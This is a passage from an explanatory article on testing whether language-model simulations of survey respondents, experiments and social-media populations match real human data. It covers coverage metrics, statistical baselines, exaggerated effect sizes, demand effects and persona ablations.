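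Dividing by the human figure matters because even among real people, few have an exact match across a hundred questions. A result of 1 means that the simulated population covers people as well as another human sample would, and a higher result means that it leaves some people further from their closest match.

The off-support ratio reverses the direction. It measures how far simulated respondents are from the nearest real person:

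off-support ratio = d₉₅(simulated → nearest human) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human)

Together, the two ratios distinguish two kinds of failure. In contraction, which is flattening applied to whole respondents, the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, because the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and leave unusual ones uncovered. In the off-support pattern, both ratios are above 1, because some simulated respondents give combinations of answers unlike those of any human in the sample. In a made-up example by Kumagae and Kaneko, the two patterns have almost the same coverage gap (2.06 and 2.17) but off-support ratios of 0.55 and 2.24.

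The team tested six models on 100 questions from each of two surveys, the World Values Survey (American respondents only) and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They grouped respondents by up to eight attributes, kept groups with at least 100 people, and simulated 100 respondents for each group they used. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers.

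| | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample of humans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Separate draws from toplines | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
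| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that reproduces each question's topline and the correlations between pairs of questions. Like the separate draws, it uses no language model.

All six language models covered people less well than drawing each answer separately from the human toplines, even though that method ignores every link between answers. Gemma, Gemini and Llama showed contraction on both surveys. The other three models produced off-support respondents on the election survey.

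Contracted models can look good if you don't check how well they match unusual people. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median distance instead of the 95th percentile, these three models beat the separate draws in five of six comparisons. The models had simulated respondents close to typical people but not to unusual ones.

The coverage gap doesn't isolate joint structure, because wrong toplines also move simulated respondents away from real ones. The team therefore adjusted every model's toplines to match the human figures in each group, which removed roughly 30% to 50% of the models' excess over 1. On the values survey, the separate draws, which have correct toplines but no links between answers, scored 1.16. The copula, which adds realistic pairwise links, scored 1.04. The adjusted models scored 1.13 to 1.15, so their answers contained some real links, but they covered only 7% to 27% of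 the distance from the separate draws to the copula. On the election survey, they covered 11% to 45%. These figures may slightly understate the links in the models' answers, because the adjustment replaced some answers at random and could have broken existing links.

Raising the temperature did not help. On the values survey, raising Qwen's temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 increased its off-support ratio from 0.81 to 1.09 but barely reduced its coverage gap, from 1.29 to 1.26. The simulated respondents became more varied, but mostly by giving combinations of answers that real people didn't give.

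Several other changes did help:

- **Showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers** lowered the coverage gap in all 12 combinations of model and survey. In two of them, the model became clearly better than the separate draws: Gemma on the values survey (1.11 against 1.16) and Llama on the election survey (1.16 against 1.27).
- **Letting GPT-5.4 nano reason before answering** lowered its gap on the election survey from 1.39 to 1.28 at the lowest level of effort. More effort brought only small further gains.
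- **Using a larger model** lowered the gap in three of four comparisons, but it also increased contraction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had off-support ratios of 0.69 on the values survey.

None of these settings beat the copula. Kumagae and Kaneko tested them on a subset of the groups, so the starting figures differ slightly from those in the table.

A builder can also game this score by adding simulated respondents, since each addition can only bring the nearest one closer or leave the distance unchanged. The score for the separate draws fell from 1.16 with 100 respondents per group to 1.00 with 10,000, which appeared as good as humans, although their answers were no more linked than before. Three of the language models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 with 10,000. Comparisons are fair only if the simulated and human samples are the same size. Copying the human respondents would bring the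 score down to 0, so a score far below 1 with equal sample sizes is a reason to look for leaked data.

### What the statistical baselines had to work with

The baselines had an advantage over the language models because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to human answers to the same questions. The copula converts each person's answers to ranks and the ranks to positions on a normal curve, then estimates how those positions correlate across questions. To create a new respondent, it draws a set of correlated positions and converts each one back into an answer, using the human topline for that question.

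In the main comparison, the baselines were fitted to a sample that included the people in the test. When the team refitted them to 100 other people from the same group, the copula's score on the values survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09, and the score for separate draws rose from 1.16 to 1.17. All six language models still did worse than both baselines on that survey. On the election survey, Llama matched the separate draws. Overlap between the samples therefore explains little of the result, but the baselines still had 100 real answers to every question.

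The study of Lithuanian employees had a similar result with more models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined the spread of answers, correlations, reliability, indirect effects and group differences into a score from 0 to 1. Each model answered as 100 of the employees, using a profile of 11 facts about each person.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
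| Copula fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best of 37 language models (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Lowest of the 37 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.59 |

The near-tie for first place depends on how the researchers weighted the five features. When they gave more weight to indirect effects and group differences, the best language model scored 0.80 and this copula scored 0.70. Anyone who reports a combined score should also report the score for each feature, since a builder could otherwise choose weights that favour a particular simulation.

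Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, it identified the simulated respondent 99% of the time for the median model and 98% for MiniMax M3, compared with 50% for guessing, so a good combined score did not mean that individual respondents looked human. The classifier may have relied on the models' obvious habit of using a narrower part of the answer scale. The standard deviation within each respondent's answers was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. For some purposes that would be a minor fault, so a classifier's success is best treated as a reason to find out which differences it detected.

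A copula can't replace a language model for questions that no human has answered, and new questions are the main reason to simulate people. But if the city already has answers from a few hundred residents and only wants a larger artificial population for the same questions, the copula is cheaper and, on this evidence, better. Before using a language model for new questions, the builder should hide residents' answers to some existing questions and check whether the model reproduces the links between those answers and the rest.

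### Predicting a correlation and reproducing it

The best contrary evidence comes from Ma and Powell's *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025). They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on subjects from climate change to guns. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and each of five levels of agreement, which took 20,160 prompts.

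The correlations implied by GPT-4o's predictions tracked the human ones well, with a correlation of 0.77 between them. Similar wording explained only a little of this agreement, since the figure was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. The model had evidently learned that Americans who want action on climate change also tend to think that guns harm society, though nothing in the statements connects the two views.

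GPT-4o also predicted individuals' answers nearly as well as a statistical model trained on the human data. Given a person's answers to the eight most similar statements, it was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the statistical model and 29.4% for chance. This suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from a language model about which attitudes go together.

However, GPT-4o got the sizes of the correlations badly wrong. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, mostly near the middle, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly due to the method, because each of GPT-4o's correlations came from only five predictions, one for each level of agreement, with almost no randomness. If the given answer goes from 1 to 5 and the predictions are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is 0.87, even though the prediction moved by only one point. Human correlations are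 more modest because people who give the same answer to one statement differ on the next.

The same thing can happen when a model produces a population. Even if its estimates of how the hundred people's answers go together were exact, always giving the likelier second answer would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 1, while separate calls would remove the links within each party. So a model can estimate accurately how attitudes go together and still produce a population in which the links between them are far too strong or far too weak.

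Including real answers in the prompt can reduce the problem. *Matching-LLM* (2024) reports that adding historical survey answers to simulations of American and Chinese respondents preserved more of the human correlations between questions on values, trust and ethics. But the comparison classed correlations by direction and statistical significance, not strength, so a simulated correlation of 0.8 could count as agreement with a human one of 0.2.

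The city could therefore use a language model to search hundreds of possible pairs of attitudes for ones that are likely to be related, and then measure those pairs in real residents. In a random sample of 300 people, an estimated correlation of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.11, which is small enough to distinguish it from the 0.6 that an over-constrained simulation might show.

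## Testing simulated experiments

A simulated experiment can still be useful when the answers fit together badly, because errors that are the same size in both conditions cancel out. But as Li and Ji's climate study showed, more realistic answers can come with less accurate estimates of effects, so a builder has to test those estimates directly. For example, the city might want to know whether a leaflet about air quality would raise support for the congestion charge.

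To simulate an experiment, you put the same simulated population through both conditions. Every persona answers once after reading the leaflet (treatment) and once without it (control), in separate calls, with nothing else in the prompt changed. Then

effect = average answer with the leaflet − average answer without it.

After reading a leaflet, a person can't show how they would have responded without it, so in experiments with people, researchers randomly assign each person to one of two conditions and compare the groups' average responses.

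The simulated and human experiments should agree on the direction of the effect, its size and how it varies between people. To compare sizes across experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which gives Cohen's d. Suppose the leaflet raises real support by 4 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so d is 0.2. If simulated support rises by 8 points with a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.8, which is four times too large. The simulation doubles the effect in points, and flattening doubles d again by halving the standard deviation. Flattening would inflate d even if the effect in points were right.

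Variation in the effect between people is harder to check. An average rise of 4 points could mean that everyone moves by 4, or that a third of residents, perhaps those who live beside busy roads, move by 12 and the rest by 0. A simulation gives a separate effect for each simulated resident, but a human experiment can't, because each person sees only one condition. Human data can show only whether the effect differs between groups, such as drivers and cyclists, and whether the leaflet changed the spread of answers.

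### Seventy experiments and 469 effects

The best evidence that models can predict experimental effects comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The team built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with the experimental material and survey questions, then compared the simulated answers across conditions.

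The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. In the published analysis, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, and well-known open-weight models also did well.

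GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team, describes the simulated effects as around twice as big as the real ones. Doubling every effect doesn't change the correlation, so a simulation with this fault could still rank a set of leaflets perfectly. But if a leaflet raises support by 3 points and the simulation predicts 6, the prediction is as far from the truth as a prediction of no effect. This also qualifies the tie with human forecasters, because GPT-4's raw predictions in the earlier version had a large root-mean-square error compared with the forecasters', as Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

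A correlation across many experiments can also hide poor rankings within each one. Suppose two leaflets about parking raise support by 1 and 2 points, and two about asthma raise it by 11 and 12. A simulation predicts 2 and 1 for the parking leaflets, and 12 and 11 for the asthma leaflets. It ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but the correlation across all four leaflets is 0.98. The simulation would not help a city choose between the two asthma leaflets.

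Megastudies, which test many interventions at once on the same outcome, are closer to the city's problem. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Interventions with the same aim probably differ less than experiments on unrelated subjects do, so a model has fewer easy differences to predict.

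Even a modest correlation can be useful when the alternative is to choose at random. Suppose the true effects of twelve leaflets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the predictions correlate with them at r. The leaflet that the simulation ranks first will beat a randomly chosen one by about 1.63 × r × 2 points on average, which is 2.8 points if r is 0.85 and 1.3 points if r is 0.4. The city could then test the three or four top-ranked leaflets on real residents. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish this kind of exploratory work from confirmatory research, which has to establish that an effect exists and needs stronger guarantees than a good track record.

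Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess several such applications, including pilot testing, choosing interventions and spotting published effects that need replication. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks. Bickley reports that averaging the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Ashokkumar's team also tested a harmful use, checking whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

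Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. That is a little surprising, because Pew's digital twins were especially wrong about Republicans, but a simulation can be wrong about Republicans' opinions and still predict how far a message shifts them. Accuracy within each group doesn't show that a simulation can predict differences in effect between groups. If every leaflet moves cyclists by 4 points more than drivers, a simulation that gave both groups the same effects could rank the leaflets perfectly within each group without predicting the 4-point difference.

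### Five experiments and one outlier

Park and colleagues tested effects on a much smaller scale, but with agents matched to real people. Their 1,052 participants took part in five published experiments, each with a random assignment to one condition, and the agents built from their interviews or demographics answered in the same conditions. The first version of the study, in 2024, used GPT-4o and gave these effect sizes:

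| What the experiment was about | Humans | Interview agents | Demographic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether intent makes harm seem worse | 9.45 | 12.59 | 13.43 |
| Emotional reactions to unfairness | 0.40 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| The benefits of stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to harm dehumanised people | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Whether power reduces trust | 0.33 | 2.97 | 5.52 |
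| Correlation with the human effects | – | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The almost perfect correlations depend on the first row. Any simulation that produced one huge effect in that experiment and small ones elsewhere would have had a high correlation. Without that row, by our own calculation rather than the study's, the correlation falls to about 0.75 for the interview agents and 0.55 for the demographic agents. With only four points left, the usual 95% interval for the 0.75 correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, so these data can't show that either kind of agent predicts effect sizes, or that interviews help.

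Both kinds of agents exaggerated the effects. The interview agents' effects were 1.3 to 9 times as large as the humans', and the demographic agents' were 1.4 to 17 times as large. For both, the ratio was highest on trust, where the human effect was only 0.33.

The latest revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, no longer has the outlying human effect of 9.45, and the human effects now range from 0.04 to 0.90. This range is far more believable, because an effect of 9.45, if it was a Cohen's d, would mean that the average treated participant was more than nine standard deviations from the average untreated one. The simulated effects still correlate with the human ones at 0.91 to 0.94 for agents built from self-descriptions, survey answers or interviews, and at 0.92 for agents built from both surveys and interviews. But with five experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.92 correlation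 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99.

The clearest result is still that the agents exaggerate effects. Demographic agents overstated them by a median factor of 8.2, and agents built from both surveys and interviews by 4.9. Part of the improvement comes from a more realistic spread of answers, which is the denominator of the effect size d. The sample an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², so a researcher who used the better agents to plan a study would still recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people required (1 / 4.9²).

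Park and colleagues chose five experiments whose effects could be detected with 1,000 people, so the results provide little evidence about small effects. They warn that with only five studies, any conclusion about other experiments is limited, and that effects within small subgroups need separate testing.

### Recalling the published result

A model may predict an effect correctly because its training data included the paper. All five of those experiments come from articles published between 2015 and 2017, long before either model was trained. The same concern applies to larger collections. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), GPT-4 stood in for the participants in 154 psychological experiments from leading journals. According to a summary in *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated questioning, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects. *Predicting Field Experiments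 with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) moved from surveys to behaviour in real settings, and reached an accuracy of about 78% on 276 field experiments from economics.

To test for recall, researchers can use experiments whose results the model can't have seen. Many studies in the archive of 70 came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed those that nobody had published or posted by then. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the earlier version, compared with 0.85 for the whole archive. Memorised results therefore can't explain the main finding. The higher correlation doesn't mean GPT-4 did better on unfamiliar studies, because a correlation also depends on how widely the true effects vary.

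This check rules out recall of a particular result but not of similar ones. A model trained on fifty experiments on political messages may predict the fifty-first from their general pattern. That is a legitimate way to choose a leaflet, since human experts do the same, but accurate predictions made this way give less reason to trust the model on a kind of policy or message that nobody has studied.

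The protection holds only if the human results became public after the training data of the model in use ended. A model trained after 2026 may have had the *Nature* paper and the studies it covers in its training data, so a builder can't rely on GPT-4's result for a newer model. It is safest to record the simulated effects before running the human experiment. The city could deposit its predictions for twelve leaflets, test four of them on residents, and compare the results. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the test.

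### Guessing what the researchers expect

Even if a model hasn't read the paper, it may infer from the prompt what the researchers hope to find. Psychologists call it a demand effect when human participants change their behaviour to suit what they think the researcher wants. They usually guard against it by hiding the purpose of the study, which is harder to do with a language model. If a prompt tells a persona about children with asthma and then asks about charging drivers, the intended effect is obvious, and the model may produce it.

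Guessing of this kind would produce effects that are in the expected direction but too large, as in both the 70 experiments and the five. But exaggerated effects alone don't prove that the model is guessing. Real participants skim, forget and get distracted, while a model takes account of every sentence in its prompt, so a leaflet could change the model's answers more than theirs even if it hasn't guessed the hypothesis.

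Experiments in which people did not respond as expected, such as the study of dehumanised victims, are more informative. The original study reported that dehumanising people makes others more willing to harm them for gain, but among Park and colleagues' participants the effect was 0.04 and not statistically significant. In the latest analysis, demographic agents nevertheless produced a significant effect in the expected direction (0.23), as did agents built from a one-paragraph self-description (0.16). Agents built from survey answers produced a significant effect in the opposite direction (−0.16). Only the agents built from interviews, alone or combined with survey answers, matched the human participants in showing no significant effect.

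The demographic agents could have been recalling the article or guessing its hypothesis. This experiment can't distinguish the two, because the published result matches the obvious guess. An unpublished experiment that found no effect would distinguish them, because the agents would have no positive result to recall.

Collections of successful experiments are a weak test for the same reason. A simulation that always produced a significant effect in the expected direction would recover nearly all the main effects reported in them, but would be useless for deciding whether a leaflet works. The 138 interactions in Cui, Li and Zhou's data, where the effect of one thing depends on another, are a harder test. GPT-4 recovered only 47% of these, compared with 76% of the main effects. Guessing that a warning will worry people is easier than guessing which people it will worry more, or under what conditions.

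A builder can add treatments designed to catch guessing:

- An inert treatment has the same length, tone and layout as the real one but should have no effect, such as a leaflet about library opening hours. Simulated support for the congestion charge should hardly move.
- A reversed hint leaves the leaflet unchanged but adds a line to the prompt suggesting that the researchers expect support to fall. If the simulated effect shrinks or changes sign, the model is following the hint.
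- A surprising result comes from a past experiment in which people did nothing, or moved the opposite way from what the researchers predicted.

A leaflet that argues against the charge is a less useful test, because a model that represented residents accurately and a model that inferred the hypothesis would both predict a fall. It is also worth testing inert treatments, such as the library leaflet, on a small human sample, in case they affect people in unforeseen ways.

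The results should include both how often the simulation finds real effects and how often it finds an effect where people showed none. They should also report effect sizes instead of relying on statistical significance, because a builder can add as many simulated participants as they like. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, an effect has to reach about 0.12 standard deviations to be significant, but with 100,000 simulated people it only has to reach 0.012.

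### Changing the background along with the treatment

An experiment requires that only the treatment differ between conditions. Random assignment achieves this with people, whose incomes and habits exist before the experiment starts. Gui and Toubia argue that it fails with a language model because nothing about the simulated person or their surroundings is fixed beyond what the prompt describes. The model fills in the rest, and those details can depend on the treatment.

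They showed this by setting the prices of 40 common grocery products at eleven levels, from zero to twice the regular price at Walmart. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played a customer deciding whether to buy one product at one price, 50 times for each combination. The researchers also asked a representative sample of 991 Americans about the same products at random prices. People bought less as the price rose, but simulated demand rose at first and then fell. This pattern remained when the researchers excluded the price of zero, which was probably rare in the model's training data.

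To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These are sensible guesses about real shops, where expensive products are often sold alongside other expensive products. But they mean that the simulated scenarios at $4 and $8 differ in more than the product's price, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of price.

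In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(purchase | do(price)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price and changes nothing else. A model trained on ordinary text is more likely to supply P(purchase | price), the chance of a purchase in the situations where that price tends to occur. The prompt that Gui and Toubia used can be read equally well as a request for either probability. The two probabilities differ, so no model can give one answer that is correct for both, and a better model may not remove this error.

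Specifying the background in the prompt doesn't reliably solve the problem. Adding demographic details to the personas improved the demand curve but did not correct it. When the prompt fixed the price of the competing product, simulated customers in the Coca-Cola example always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its competitor and never if it cost more. A detail that real shoppers often ignore had become the most important fact in the prompt. Gui and Toubia then added facts about real people in twelve stages, going from 14 demographic variables to 30 variables that included attitudes to spending, financial literacy and personality. The error fell at first, then rose. Extra detail can even make a prompt more ambiguous. If it mentions a health article, the sugar content and a soda tax, it is unclear which of them the experiment varies.

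Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment. The new prompt says that the researchers draw the price at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know it was randomised. The model then predicts what that customer will do. In tests of GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, this cut the average error by between 1% and more than 60%. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. The error is the average distance between the simulated and human shares of people who would buy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

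| Training of the model | Tested with the customer prompt | Tested with the prompt that describes the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Human survey, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Human survey, experiment described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon purchases, customer prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon purchases, experiment described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

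For the trained versions, the researchers fine-tuned the model on three groups of products, such as drinks and snacks, and tested it on the fourth. The Amazon records contain only completed purchases, so they leave out people who saw a price and decided not to buy. Training on these records made the results considerably worse when the prompts didn't make clear where the data came from, but only slightly worse when the prompts described the experiment.

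In the top row, the untrained model with the ordinary prompt did worse than always predicting that half of customers will buy, a guess that ignores both product and price and can never be wrong by more than 0.5. An error of 0.397 is still very large. Training on human answers about other products reduced the error far more than the new prompt did, but it requires collecting those answers first.

Gui and Toubia's main comparison also has a flaw, because the new prompt changes the model's role as well as describing the randomisation. The old prompt gives the model the role of a customer, while the new one gives it the role of an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change of role. A prompt that kept the expert role but didn't describe the randomisation would separate the two effects.

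Unstated background details may help explain why results vary so much between kinds of experiment. A price is more likely than a short survey message to make a model simulate a different town or shop. Gui and Toubia also note that digital twins in the Twin-2K-500 project were accurate about individuals but reproduced only about half of the average effects in eleven behavioural economics experiments.

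The prompt can describe the design and still follow the advice to hide the hypothesis if it states what varies but not what the researchers expect. The city's prompt would explain that officials send the leaflet to a random half of residents, that the other half receive nothing, and that neither half knows about the comparison. The city should test the library leaflet with the same prompt, since describing an experiment may itself make the model more likely to produce an effect. Before collecting any simulated opinions, the city can also repeat Gui and Toubia's blank-filling test at almost no cost. It would ask the model, with and without the leaflet, how good the local buses are, how polluted the air is and how the resident usually gets to work. If the model describes better buses when the resident has received the leaflet, adding the leaflet has also changed the resident's simulated circumstances.

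## Testing populations of agents that interact

In the simulations described so far, each simulated person answers alone, so one person's mistaken answer cannot affect anyone else. In a simulated society, agents read what other agents write and decide whom to reply to and whom to follow, so an error in the personas can grow into a pattern across the whole population. Researchers can easily mistake such a pattern for a discovery, because they build simulated societies to find patterns that nobody programmed.

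This happened with a simulated version of Twitter. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether a different design could make social media less divisive. They wrote personas from real participants' answers to the American National Election Studies, and GPT-4o mini decided what 500 users would post, repost and follow over 10,000 steps. They measured segregation with the E–I (external–internal) index:

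E–I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / (ties between parties + ties within parties).

The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from another party, and about 0 if two parties of equal size mix freely. Over five runs it averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six redesigns, such as showing posts in chronological order or hiding follower counts. The redesign that was most effective at reducing segregation promoted posts that scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, but it raised the index only to −0.74, with 13% of ties crossing party lines. They concluded that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, where reposting and following reinforce each other. A news story about the study was headlined "Social media probably can't be fixed".

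### Deleting a few sentences

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested whether the segregation came from the personas instead. Törnberg had also worked on the original study. The team kept the platform fixed, with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and 10 random seeds for each version, and changed only the text describing the agents. They deleted three kinds of statement, one after another:

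1. What the person loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump". The software had written "love" for any survey rating of 90 or more out of 100, and "hate" for any rating of 10 or less.
2. The person's party, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
3. The person's vote in 2020.

The agents still had political views after all three deletions. Each persona included an ideology ("slightly liberal", for example) and the national problems the agent considered most important, along with the agent's demographics, job and interests.

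An agent on this platform reads ten posts and can repost one of them, share a news headline or do nothing. It sees the author's biography and decides whether to follow only after reposting. A new tie therefore takes two decisions, and their errors multiply. Suppose real users see equally many posts from each side, are half as likely to repost an opponent as an ally, and are half as likely to follow the opponent afterwards. Ties between parties then form at a quarter of the rate of ties within them, and make up 20% of the total. If the personas halve the relative likelihood at each step, from a half to a quarter, the rate falls to a sixteenth and the share to 6%, less than a third of what it should be.

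Before each simulation, the agents also answered a questionnaire about the two parties. The table combines its results with those from the network.

| Statements deleted | Gap between feelings for own and other party | Traits attributed to the parties | Cross-party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points wider than in the survey | Good ones for own party, bad ones for the other | Almost none |
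| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | No change | Almost none |
| Loves, hates and party | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Near the Twitter figure for Republicans, too few for Democrats |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Narrower still | Less one-sided | Near the Twitter figure for Democrats too |

With the full personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The agents had not yet read any posts, so the platform can't have caused this. Deleting the loves, hates and party from the personas together produced the largest statistically significant change in the network. Strong partisans' tendency to get more reposts also weakened, but agents' tendency to form tight clusters did not change significantly. The results were similar with four language models and two ways of ordering the feed,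 although the team ran the newest model, GPT-5.4 mini, with only 200 agents and 2,000 steps because of its cost.

Each agent also had a public biography of up to 140 characters, which other agents saw when deciding whether to follow it. Deleting the partisan statements from the biographies alone made little difference, but deleting them from the internal personas as well made a large one. The internal persona therefore seems to matter much more than the public biography. But the team didn't edit the internal personas alone, so the experiment can't show whether the biographies contributed to the larger change.

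The Twitter figures come from two studies of unusually political people. Among American legislators, 21.5% of ties crossed party lines, which is an E–I index of −0.57. Among users who followed politicians in 2012, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Ordinary users may well be less segregated than either group, so a simulation of the general public that matches these figures could be too segregated.

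No version of the personas matched every benchmark. With all three kinds of statement deleted, 22.4% of Republican agents and 46.0% of Democratic agents said they would follow a member of the other party. The Republican figure is close to the 20% on Twitter, but the Democratic figure is well above the 33%. This difference between the parties resembles the Twitter data but contradicts a field experiment in which members of both parties favoured their own side equally. A builder could easily pick the version closest to 21.5% and call the simulation validated. Michailidis and colleagues warn against this, because an ablation measures how much a conclusion depends on the personas and can't identify the right persona.

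The result seriously weakens the claim that the platform's structure caused the segregation, since deleting a few sentences did more than the best of the six redesigns. In the original study, Larooij and Törnberg also found that a tenth of users had at least three quarters of the followers, and that showing posts chronologically made attention much more equal. The ablation study didn't measure this inequality, which may really come from the design of the feed.

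### Opinions that are always switched on

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. Respondents give opinions on every topic in a survey, whether or not they care about it. Someone who rates a party 5 out of 100 may not think about politics again for weeks, but the persona includes a statement that this person hates the party, and that statement is in the model's prompt for every decision. In a classical agent-based model, the researcher sets how much each attribute matters. A persona doesn't include these weights, so the language model has to infer them, and it seems to give partisan statements far too much weight. This would also explain the caricatures that models produce in single answers.

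The evidence for this explanation is indirect. An earlier workshop paper, *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), stated it as the cause, while the full study calls it one possible explanation. To test whether other interests would weaken the effect of politics, the team told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political segregation did not change. Segregation by soccer increased as the team deleted political statements, as you would expect if the statements compete for influence, but it soon levelled off and stayed far below political segregation.

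One sentence about soccer adds very little non-political detail, so the test doesn't rule out that a long interview would help. Michailidis and colleagues think it might, because people in interviews mostly talk about what matters to them. A more direct test of their explanation would keep the political statements but show them to the model only when a post is about politics. If segregation fell as much as it did when the team deleted the statements, constant exposure would be the likely cause.

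A party label can cause the problem even without any loves or hates. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues gave language models 50 personas that listed only gender, age, race, religion and party, and had the models choose friends for one persona at a time. They measured homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, by comparing the number of ties between groups with the number expected if people chose friends at random.

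| Network | Ties between parties, compared with chance | Share of all ties if the parties are the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users who follow politicians | 47% fewer | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown who is already friends with whom | 66% fewer | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown only the personas | 82% fewer | 9% |

The other five models segregated the parties even more. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no friendships between parties, so the network split in two. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for its reasons, its explanations included party for 86.7% of the friends it chose and religion for 43.0%. Party still dominated after the researchers shuffled the attributes so that party no longer correlated with race or religion. The model also seemed to understate how much people prefer friends of their own race and religion.

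Chang and colleagues then had the model invent interests for each persona. This did not reduce political homophily, because the interests were political stereotypes. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans. Editing the biographies on the simulated Twitter may have had so little effect for a similar reason, since agents could still guess a user's party from the remaining text and posts.

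These networks resembled eight real friendship networks by other measures, including how many ties they had, how tightly people clustered and how short the paths between them were. On average, they were closer to the real networks than the best classical network model was, even though the researchers had fitted the classical models to the real data. So a simulated network can have a realistic shape and still be badly wrong about who is friends with whom.

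### Why believable behaviour is a weak test

Many researchers judge a simulated society by whether it looks right. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective assessment was the main method of validation in 22 of them and the only method in 15. This included asking people whether the behaviour was believable, or pointing out a loose resemblance to well-known social patterns. Some studies used a language model as the judge. Most of the 35 reported a single run. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have counted a few differently.

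Believability is a weak test partly because people judge one action or conversation at a time. Each time a strong Democrat declines to follow a Trump supporter, the refusal is believable. It is unrealistic that almost nobody ever accepts, but a reader can't see this in a single exchange. Larooij and Törnberg add that untrained readers are poor at telling machine text from human text, even where software finds clear differences in style.

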